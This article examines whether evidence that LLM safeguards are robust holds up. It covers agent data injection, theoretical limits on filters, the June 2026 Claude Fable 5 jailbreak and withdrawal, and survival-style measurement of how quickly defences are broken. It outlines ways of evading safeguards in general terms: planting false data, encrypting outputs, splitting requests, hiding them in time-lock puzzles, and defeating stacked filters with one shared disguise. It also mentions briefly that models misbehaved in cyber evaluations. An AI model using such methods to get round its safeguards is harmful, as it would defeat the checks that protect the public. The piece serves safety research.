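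Separating instructions from data doesn't stop every attack, either. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that plant false data instead of instructions, for example to make a comment seem to come from a trusted person. The agent then carries out the user's real task using the attacker's information. Planted instructions had succeeded at most 0.7% of the time against leading agent defences, while false data succeeded up to 50% of the time. Most existing defences failed to stop false data reliably. Earlier tests had missed this because they mostly planted instructions. CaMeL also checks where data came from, which should help, but only if its labels separate what an attacker can write in an email or comment from what the service fills in.

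Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are also difficult to secure, because even a fixed plan relies on untrusted screen images to find the right button. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the design to such agents and added checks for manipulated screens, but fake cookie banners still got past the checks. CaMeL's designers have also shown that it can leak information indirectly. For instance, if the program takes an action visible to outsiders only when a private fact is true, anyone watching learns the fact. CaMeL controls actions, but it can't ensure that a summary of a deceptive web page is true.

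Narisetty and colleagues point out that researchers have tested designs of this kind mostly on fixed attacks. They ran a small adaptive test of a related system, Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of rules. Progent cut the success rate of the fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The test used one weak model and one handwritten attack template, so the result is encouraging but limited evidence.

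### Proofs that some safeguards must fail

Other researchers have tried to prove that certain safeguards can't work. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied training that makes bad behaviour rare without removing it. They treat a model as a mixture:

model = *w* · (badly behaved part) + (1 − *w*) · (well-behaved part)

Each sentence in the prompt that is typical of the badly behaved part is evidence that the text comes from that part, so the model gives it more weight. If *w* is above zero and the two parts are different enough, a prompt of

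(1/β) · [ log(1/*w*) + log(1/ε) + log 4 ]

sentences makes the whole model behave almost as badly as its bad part. Here β measures how strongly each sentence favours the bad part, and ε is how close the behaviour has to get.

If *w* is about two in a billion, log(1/*w*) is 20. With β = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. Making *w* a thousand times smaller adds only 0.7 of a sentence. These values of *w* and β are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models, and about three sentences did change the behaviour of Llama 2 13B Chat. But the researchers couldn't extract the model's real parts, so they used a version fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in. They also tested traits such as disagreeableness, which are very different from weapons instructions.

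It is still uncertain whether real models are mixtures of this kind. The theorem also applies to a model without outside filters, but many companies now put classifiers around their models, and these should catch a prompt made of openly bad sentences. The theorem is a good reason not to rely on refusal training alone, but it doesn't show that a complete deployed system must fail.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that an output filter can't detect harmful content if a user gets the model to encrypt its answer with a method that only the user can reverse. Any text the filter sees could be the encrypted form of something dangerous, so the filter must allow everything or block everything.

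This assumes that the model can carry out any such transformation accurately. Glukhov and colleagues admit that models make mistakes, though one that can run code might come close. The proof also assumes a filter that sees only the output and has to allow some text it can't interpret. Anthropic's exchange classifier reads the question too, and a company can block unreadable answers, though this would inconvenience some legitimate users. The paper's second argument is harder to counter. An attacker can ask for several harmless pieces in separate conversations and put them together afterwards. The attacker has to know how the pieces fit, but the model doesn't need any unusual ability. Glukhov and colleagues recommend controlling access and monitoring users, as in ordinary computer security.

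*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers filters that use less computation than the model they protect. Its proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. An attacker hides a harmful request inside such a puzzle and disguises it as an ordinary prompt. The model has enough computing time to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. A related theorem covers output filters, even those with more computing power than the model, when neither can assess the harm directly.

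Deployed filters usually meet the assumption about cost, because a company wouldn't want to pay for a filter as large as its main model. The other assumptions are less realistic. The proof shows that filtering prompts must fail for at least one model, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may be contrived. Their broader conclusion, that filters outside a model can't make it safe, goes further than the proof. The theorem also doesn't cover filters that read the model's internal values, as the probe in Anthropic's January 2026 system does. The proof therefore doesn't show that this system must fail, but the evidence that it works still comes from people trying to break it.

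## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its evidence that the safeguards worked came from attempts by people and programs to break them. On 12 June, after researchers at Amazon reported a way to bypass the safeguards, the US government put export controls on the model and Anthropic shut it off for every user. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the model returned on 1 July. The bypass was consistent with Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but it is harder to reconcile with the company's broader claim that breaking the safeguards was extremely difficult.

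### What Anthropic claimed at launch

Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic offered only to vetted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes some of the abilities that Fable 5's extra safeguards have to block. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 wrote a full working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) in 88.4% of trials. Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model until then, did so in 8.8%.

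Fable 5's cyber safeguards follow Anthropic's two-stage design of January 2026, which uses a probe and a classifier. If the two together flag a request, Opus 4.8 usually answers it instead of Fable 5. As long as this works, an attacker can get no more from Fable 5 than from Opus 4.8.

Anthropic wrote that breaking these safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". It expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be perfect. It also distinguished task-specific jailbreaks, which get the model to do one cyber task, from universal ones.

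| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two task-specific ones |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of short cyber tasks |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then sometimes several steps of an agent's task |
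| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | Exploited a Firefox flaw, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | Failed to get ransomware |

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that its own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations had together spent thousands of hours on red-teaming. None of them had found a universal jailbreak.

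Much of that effort went into attacking Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. The figure of over 1,000 hours that The Hacker News (2026) reported at launch matches the public bounty, which used Opus 4.8. The private bounty used Fable 5, but at the public bounty's pace of about 100 attempts an hour, its 2,000 submissions would take only 20 hours, though a submission may have taken more work than an attempt. Unlike customers, participants also couldn't automate their attacks through Anthropic's programming interface or go back a step after the classifier blocked them.

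The best evidence about the released safeguards came from the UK institute, and it was mixed. Within hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a whole one. The institute warned that these results were interim and that the times didn't measure how robust Fable 5 was relative to other models. Anthropic's expectation that the classifiers would last several days makes sense only if it refers to long tasks or universal jailbreaks. The system card available on launch day disclosed that experts had already got past the safeguards on shorter questions.

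### Three days on the market

The first public claim of a jailbreak appeared soon after the release. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the person who posted it had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models. Getting past a refusal doesn't turn off the classifiers. Anthropic said a real jailbreak would have to defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack.

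Amazon's report had much larger consequences. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on the night of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to get "information that could be used in cyberattacks". Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. An Amazon spokesperson told Axios only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

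Some officials had doubted the guardrails since the release, according to We Got This Covered's summary of Politico's reporting. They also had reason to fear the underlying model, Mythos. On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said the head of the National Security Agency had told him that, in an authorised test, Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. TechSpot reported this, citing The Economist, so the account is indirect, and it concerns Mythos rather than Fable 5. But if officials believed it, they would have taken any report of a bypass very seriously.

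Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and didn't explain the threat. Both sides agree that Anthropic kept the model running until the government forced it to act.

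The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and users lost access by about 10 p.m. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that the US government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

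### What the bypass produced

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms both results.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and serves on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, read the Amazon report after Anthropic sent it to her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 initially refused to help, but the researchers then got it to do the work, with several manual steps of their own. By her account, they did not use the model to discover anything unknown and dangerous.

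Anthropic gave the same material to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities. Eight models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability specific to Mythos.

This is good evidence that Amazon's results gave attackers nothing new, but it doesn't show much about what else the technique could have done. If the test code contains only flaws that every model can find, the strongest model will look no more dangerous than the weakest. Testing whether the bypass unlocked Fable 5's special abilities would require flaws that only a Mythos-level model can find, and Anthropic's account of the episode includes no such result.

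The comparison with weaker models also doesn't show that the safeguards held. For most of its launch tests, Anthropic chose tasks that the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually do, so that any failure would be due to the safeguards and not to a lack of ability. Anthropic counted each such task that Fable 5 completed as a success for the attacker. By the same rule, Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard, even though they gained little by it.

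Anthropic responds that jailbreaks differ in severity. It sets its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin around the dangerous ones, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak gets answers to requests within the margin, or sometimes to ambiguous ones, but not to clearly harmful ones. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets one specific kind of dangerous help, and a universal jailbreak gets a whole class of it. Anthropic classifies every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor.

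The distinction is reasonable, but Anthropic set it out in this form only after the dispute. In the system card, it had described the blocks as covering "dual-use" activities, which can serve attackers or defenders. Looking for vulnerabilities is a standard example. In a later post on the safeguards, Anthropic classifies vulnerabilities that other models can already find as low-risk, but it still blocks much of the low-risk category as a precaution. So the bypass got the model to do something Anthropic had intended to block, though mostly to keep attackers from doing worse things.

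### The repair and what it cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It says that in the remaining cases the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. This second claim matters because an attacker can repeat a request many times. Anthropic doesn't give the number of trials behind the 99% figure, which covers only the technique in Amazon's report. Like OpenAI's 0% result after it repaired GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards, the figure is evidence that the fix works against one known attack.

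Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that they agree the safeguards are, in Anthropic's words, "extraordinarily strong", but it gives no numbers and doesn't describe the tests. If this report is accurate, it is awkward for the government's case, because the judgment includes the safeguards that Amazon's researchers got past.

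When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic had just shown that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities. A user who tries the technique today may therefore get much the same help from the older model. The new classifier still makes sense as a way to keep people from using Fable 5 itself, in case the technique would also have worked for harder tasks.

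Anthropic admits that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but has not said how much more often. At launch, the safeguards switched users to Opus 4.8 in under 5% of sessions. The Hacker News points out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on false alarms. Users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

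Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. If Anthropic's 99% figure is right, she was wrong about the fix, but the extra false alarms support her prediction about defenders. She titled a later post *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*.

### Whether the launch evidence had failed

The government's strongest argument is that Fable 5 gave the public a Mythos-level model with safeguards as the main barrier to misuse. Within about two days of release, outsiders had got the model to do something it had refused to do. Fortune (2026) reports that even Moussouris, who opposed the controls, found the jailbreak easy. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if researchers in the United States could do this, foreign adversaries could too.

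On this view, it matters little that weaker models could find the same flaws. Nobody could have known on 12 June how far the technique would extend, and the UK institute was still working to extend a jailbreak of its own. An official told Axios that the administration didn't regard other models as national security threats because they fell below the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking said it would never have imposed export controls if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the report as isolated. Sacks added that Anthropic itself had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

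Anthropic argued that the bypass did not contradict its earlier claims. It had said that non-universal jailbreaks would exist and had published examples: two from the public bounty, the 5% of tasks its automated attacker completed, and the UK institute's partial success. It had also concluded that Fable 5 gave attackers no advantage over Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, and Amazon's results are consistent with that. Anthropic further argued that withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. GPT-5.6 Sol went on sale the following month, although the UK institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing.

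By 14 June, over 40 security experts had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), they argued that other leading models have the same problem Amazon flagged, and that the controls hurt defenders more than attackers. But Moussouris, who signed the letter, acknowledges that her colleagues hadn't read the report. The letter is therefore better evidence of how much defenders value these models than of what the bypass could do.

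Moussouris got the report from Anthropic and believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. She argues that Amazon's researchers did not bypass a guardrail, because they had asked for the kind of help that defenders need every day. She told The Atlantic, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic isn't paying her. Her account is still limited support for either side, because it is one expert's reading of a document supplied by the model's developer.

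The public evidence fits Anthropic's reading of the bypass better. Nobody has published evidence that the technique produced anything a weaker model couldn't, and the bypass did not disprove the claim about universal jailbreaks. But "extremely difficult" was too broad. The launch tests mostly measured whether attackers could complete serious offensive tasks, such as writing ransomware or breaking into a system. They gave little reason to think that every way of getting Fable 5 to give blocked help would be hard to find, and the UK institute's results already suggested otherwise. The claim was therefore an overstatement at launch, and the evidence had not become outdated.

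The government lifted the controls after Anthropic had added the new classifier, but that doesn't settle how serious the weakness was. It could have been a real weakness that needed repair, or a minor one that both sides wanted to stop arguing about. The Center for a New American Security still described the severity as contested on 26 June. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon and other companies.

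### Later tests of Fable 5 and its successor

Two outside reports appeared while the model was offline. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Three other models judged every apparent success by majority vote. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both resisted most attacks, and fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked. Most of the successes came from adaptive attacks that kept revising the prompt, which agrees with the earlier re-tests of published defences. The requests covered many kinds of harm, so the overall result doesn't measure the cyber classifiers.

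*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports tests by 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models. Of the jailbreaks 0DIN already knew, 11 worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The suspension cut the testing short, so Hall treats 11 as a minimum. The fall from 130 to 11 probably exaggerates the improvement, as tests with old attack prompts tend to do. One of Anthropic's outside testers had tried harmful cyber requests with 30 public jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. Such counts therefore depend heavily on which jailbreaks and requests are used.

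According to Anthropic, expert testers had still not found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by 30 June. Anthropic released its successor, Fable 5.1, in September. In the system card, the company reports that Fable 5.1's cyber abilities are at least as strong as those of Mythos 5. It also raises its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Those incidents are a separate problem from users getting past the safeguards.

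## How long robustness evidence lasted

The dispute over Fable 5's safeguards became public three days after the model's release. Other robustness claims lasted for months before anyone published a result against them, and one has largely held for nearly nine years. In the table, each interval runs from the first publication of a claim to the first public result against it. Some dates are accurate only to the month. "Within" marks cases where someone may have published an earlier break.

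| Claim | First published | First public result against it | Interval | Break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation stops adversarial examples | 14 November 2015 | July 2016 | About 8 months | Full |
| Adversarial training resists small changes to images | June 2017 | None by May 2026 | Nearly 9 years so far | Largely held |
| Seven ICLR 2018 defences resist white-box attacks | October 2017 | 1 February 2018 | About 3 months | Full for six, partial for one |
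| Circuit Breakers resists attacks on embeddings | June 2024 | July 2024 | About 1 month | Full |
| Circuit Breakers resists attacks in ordinary text | June 2024 | By December 2024 | Within 6 months | Partial, then full in October 2025 |
| TAR resists retraining | August 2024 | December 2024 | About 4 months | Full |
| Constitutional Classifiers resist universal jailbreaks | 31 January 2025 | About 8 February 2025 | About 8 days | Full |
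| Meta SecAlign resists prompt injection | July 2025 | By October 2025 | Within 3 months | Full |
| Fable 5's cyber safeguards are extremely difficult to break | 9 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 3 days | Disputed |
| Fable 5 has no known universal jailbreak | 9 June 2026 | None by 30 June 2026 | 3 weeks at last report | Held to that date |

(The October 2017 date is the conference's deadline for submitting papers.)

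Fully breaking a safeguard doesn't always disprove what its designers said. When the public test of Constitutional Classifiers opened, The Decoder (2025) reported that the system's designers had acknowledged it might not stop every universal jailbreak. The entry for adversarial training is based on *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), which describes the method as still robust in tests but subject to much the same limits that researchers had noted by 2018.

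### When to start the clock

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues published the first version of *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* on 14 November 2015. Carlini and Wagner published their break of the defence about eight months later, in July 2016. The interval is only five to ten weeks if counted from 24 May 2016, when Papernot and colleagues first presented the work at a major security conference.

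Distillation is a training method rather than a product, so it has no obvious deployment date. Attackers had access as soon as the paper came out, because they could build a distilled network themselves, as Carlini and Wagner did using the original network design. Counting from first access therefore gives eight months again. These figures are weak evidence of how hard the defence was to break. A slightly modified standard attack was enough, so most of the eight months may have passed before anyone seriously tried to break it.

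The choice of starting date matters more for Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma and colleagues submitted their paper on 31 January 2025, and Anthropic opened a public demo on 3 February. Participants broke through the safeguard about five days after the demo opened, or about eight days after the paper's submission. The demo's opening is the closest equivalent to a deployment date.

Some attackers had access much earlier through the private bounty, but to a much stricter prototype than the system in the demo. The bounty ran for two months and its results are in the January paper, so it must have started by about the end of November 2024. Counting from then, the safeguard would have lasted at least ten weeks, but that adds the bounty's two months to the demo's five days as if both had tested the same system.

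How long the evidence lasted also depends on what counts as a break. Willison (2025) was disappointed that the private bounty's goal was a single universal jailbreak, because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. By that standard, the bounty's participants had broken the prototype before Anthropic published anything about it.

A test can also end before participants find a way to break a safeguard. Anthropic had scheduled the demo to close on 10 February. Participants broke the safeguard in five days, but if they had needed eight, the demo would have ended first and the safeguard would have been recorded as unbroken.

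### Why the table can't give a half-life

The eight intervals in the table that ended in a full, partial or disputed break have a median of about three months. The table can't show how long it takes for half of all robustness claims to fail, mainly because of how its cases were selected.

Researchers have more reason to attack a well-known defence than an obscure one, and a successful attack makes a better paper than a failed one. The timing also depends on a small number of people. Nicholas Carlini co-authored four of the eight results, those against distillation, the ICLR 2018 defences, TAR and Meta SecAlign, so those intervals partly reflect when he and his colleagues got around to attacking each defence.

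A defence that nobody attacks can look durable for years. *A Few Steps Further* classifies fifteen defences against harmful fine-tuning and tests six of them. Some of the other nine may be strong, but the lack of a published break is weak evidence of that if few people have tried to break them. Researchers have, by contrast, attacked adversarial training repeatedly since 2017.

The ICLR 2018 study comes closest to avoiding this problem. Athalye and colleagues chose defences by a rule, so their list included some that might survive, such as adversarial training. But the study covers only one conference, and all seven breaks have the same date because they appeared in the same paper, so they are closer to one observation than seven for estimating how long defences last.

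Private breaks can also make the measured interval too long, because a break may become public some time after it happens. For Fable 5, the interval is three days when measured to the public date, but two when measured to Amazon's private warning. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* relays a Semafor report that the US government suspected a group linked to China had already used the method. The basis for that suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic disputed it. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute got answers to individual cyber questions before the model was released, so the interval is negative if those answers count as a break.

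Whether a successful attack that was kept private becomes public depends partly on who runs the model. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5, partly to study jailbreaks, so it might find an attack that nobody reported. The developer of a downloaded model such as Meta SecAlign has no logs to search.

### How survival analysis treats unbroken safeguards

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They don't know how long those patients will live, but leaving them out would make the disease look deadlier than it is. Survival analysis treats these cases as censored, meaning that it counts each patient as having lived at least as long as the study followed them.

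In the usual method, the researcher works out, for each period, what share of the cases still under observation survived it, then multiplies those shares together. Suppose a study follows ten safeguards and attackers break one in the first month, leaving 90%. The developers of two others then replace them, so those two leave the study unbroken. In the second month, attackers break one of the remaining seven. The estimated share surviving both months is

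90% × 6/7 ≈ 77%

Leaving out the two replaced safeguards would give a survival rate of 75% (six of eight), while assuming that both would have survived would give 80% (eight of ten). The differences are small here, but they grow as more safeguards are replaced early.

This method only works if the safeguards that drop out of the sample are about as likely to fail as those that stay. A developer may replace a safeguard because it has started to look weak, and the method then overestimates how long safeguards last. Researchers may also stop attacking a defence because they have lost interest in it, which is little evidence of how strong it is.

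To measure properly how long robustness evidence lasts, researchers would have to list safeguards before knowing which ones fail. For each, they would need to record when attackers first had access, any changes to the system, and the date of any break under an agreed definition. They would also need to record failed attacks and how much work went into them. Otherwise a safeguard that nobody attacked for two years would count as having survived two years of attack. Failed attacks are probably the hardest data to collect, since people have little reason to publish them.

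### Studies that measure survival in other units

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have systematically measured how much calendar time passed before new attacks overturned evidence of robustness. The closest studies measure how many attempts, training steps or dollars an attacker needs.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences meant to stop a model from revealing its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. Each defence first faced 25 rounds of attack, or 250 attacks in total. The undefended model revealed its whole prompt immediately. Filtering the model's output stopped every leak, whether used alone or in a multi-layer system. The other defences leaked some information but didn't fail completely.

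The study then tested each defence until it had a critical leak, meaning one that scored at least 0.9 out of 1, or had faced 500 rounds. Every defence that relied on the model itself had a critical leak in under 300 rounds. The output filter and the layered system had none in 500 rounds. Their results are censored, so how much longer they would have lasted against this attacker is unknown. A tester who had stopped at 25 rounds would have recorded no critical leaks for any defence.

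*A Few Steps Further* similarly tracks how harmful and how capable a model becomes as an attacker continues harmful fine-tuning, instead of reporting only the result after a fixed number of steps. The attack uses the same training objective and data throughout, so if a defence fails later, the cause is more training rather than a cleverer attack.

In July 2026, the security research non-profit FAR.AI measured the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which it defined as an attack that works on more than three quarters of harmful requests in a domain. It tried 1,500 combinations of publicly documented jailbreak techniques on each of four leading models. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), finding a universal jailbreak cost roughly $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI puts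 the cost for those two models at more than $14,200.

Reporting $14,200 as a minimum is sensible for a censored result, because further testing can raise the figure. But that minimum applies only to searches like FAR.AI's, which recombined public techniques, and may not hold for an expert who can invent a new one. The UK AI Security Institute's testers, who appear to have had more access than FAR.AI, repeatedly found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol before its launch. OpenAI worked to fix those jailbreaks.

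### Calendar time, expert hours and time until a fix

People often use "how long a safeguard lasted" to mean any of three things: the calendar time until somebody breaks it, the hours of expert work needed to break it, or the time the developer then needs to fix it.

The number of days a safeguard lasts under attack is roughly the hours of work needed to break it divided by the hours attackers spend on it each day. The public demo of Constitutional Classifiers attracted 339 active participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on it, or about 11 hours each. They put in those hours in about a week, while one person working 40 hours a week would need nearly two years. If a developer makes a safeguard ten times harder to break and ten times as many equally skilled people attack it, it lasts about as long as before.

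The 40-fold rise in effort reported by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), from ten minutes to over seven hours, is also small in calendar time, since both breaks fit within a working day. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the two attacks performed similarly once the expert had found them. The extra hours would matter a lot to an attacker who gives up after an afternoon but very little to one prepared to spend a week.

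Davies, who presented those times, called them "a pretty rough metric". He also said his team needed about 30 minutes for some companies' latest models and about five hours for others. In two years of this work, he had seen attackers respond to each improvement with more sophisticated methods, and he expected attacks to keep getting more complex. If he's right, the hours of work needed to invent an attack could keep rising without safeguards lasting more weeks or months, because attackers would also get better tools and put in more work.

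An attack can even exist before the model does. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak written for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, worked on the new model without any changes. The new safeguards therefore never worked against this attack, and the developer still hadn't fixed a publicly known vulnerability by the time it had trained and released a whole new model.

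The fix for Fable 5 was relatively quick: Anthropic had a classifier against the reported technique within 18 days of the export controls. The model would have been exposed for that whole period if it had stayed online, but the public couldn't use it for most of that time.

When a company runs its own model, how quickly it fixes a broken safeguard can matter more than how long the safeguard lasted. If attackers break one safeguard every month and the developer fixes each break within an hour, the attackers have a working method for at most 12 hours a year. If they break another safeguard only once a year but the fix takes six months, they have a working method for half the year. Anthropic took a similar view in its statement of 12 June. It thought someone would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually, so it aimed to make them very expensive to produce and to detect and shut down successful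 attacks quickly. The company didn't say there how quickly it can do this.

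## How developers and evaluators changed their tests and claims

By 2026 some leading companies were planning for attackers to eventually break their safeguards. They described how much effort an attack would take, stacked several safeguards, promised quick repairs, and had begun to grade jailbreaks by severity. Researchers had also developed a way to estimate risk from red-teaming results. The evidence that these changes work is uneven, and much of it comes from the companies themselves.

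### From "robust" to the cost of an attack

In 2024 the Circuit Breakers paper called its method "highly robust against adversarial attacks". In 2026, when Anthropic brought back Fable 5, it wrote that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. It claimed instead that its classifiers make jailbreaks very hard to produce, that most jailbreaks unlock nothing dangerous, and that other safeguards limit the damage from the rest.

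OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card gives figures for similar claims: the computing time OpenAI spent searching for universal jailbreaks, and the share of cybersecurity tasks an attacker could complete with the best one. Google's position is vaguer. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) quotes the company as stating that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Google thus acknowledges the weakness but makes no claim that outsiders can test.

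Later testers can check the stated cost of breaking a safeguard only if it comes with a description of the attacker. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* reports that in FAR.AI's July 2026 test, 1,000 random combinations of public techniques produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. Another 500 combinations guided by experts produced 385. An expert-guided combination was therefore about 12 times as likely to work as a random one, so the cost of breaking the same safeguard depends heavily on the attacker's expertise.

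*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's own account of the test, also notes that companies still often compare a model with its predecessors. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic called Fable 5's safeguards "substantially more effective" than those of any model deployed before. OpenAI likewise compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that got through its cyber jailbreak tests fell from 41% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra. This is a real improvement on those tests, but the figure doesn't cover an attacker who keeps trying.

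Some outside testers now publish the number of attempts alongside their results. Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, opened a public tracker of AI risks in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that prompt injections compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. The tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, which a refusal rate based on single attempts would not show.

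FAR.AI has published a minimal standard that defines the attacks a leading model should withstand. These attacks all use public techniques, so FAR.AI says that meeting the standard does not make a model secure.

### Layers that fail together

Anthropic combines its classifiers with refusal training, limits on who gets access, and later analysis of how people used the model. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes activation classifiers, another layer that OpenAI is developing. These monitor a model's internal signals as it writes, and can interrupt a reply or block an agent's tool calls.

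The argument for layering safeguards is that their miss rates multiply if they fail independently. Three such safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks would together let through only 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that 5% of attacks use a disguise that none of the three can recognise. Each safeguard misses 5.26% of the remaining attacks, so its overall miss rate is still 10%:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526 ≈ 0.10

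But the share of attacks that gets past all three is now

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526³ ≈ 0.050

That is 5%, or 50 times the earlier figure. A tester who measured each safeguard by itself would see no difference between the two cases. The tester has to try the second safeguard on the attacks that got past the first. It will miss 10% of those attacks if the failures are independent, and 53% with the shared disguise. An attacker who discovers the disguise will use it every time, so every attack will get through.

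Layers of defence are likely to share weaknesses. Developers may train a model's refusals and its filters on the same known jailbreaks, which leaves both vulnerable to the same new ones. An attacker can also search for a single input that gets past every layer, as Nasr and colleagues did with pairs of defences.

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its classifiers keep working after a user gets past the model's refusals. That rules out one kind of joint failure, but separate programs can still make the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and second-stage classifier tended to make different mistakes, which is better evidence of independence.

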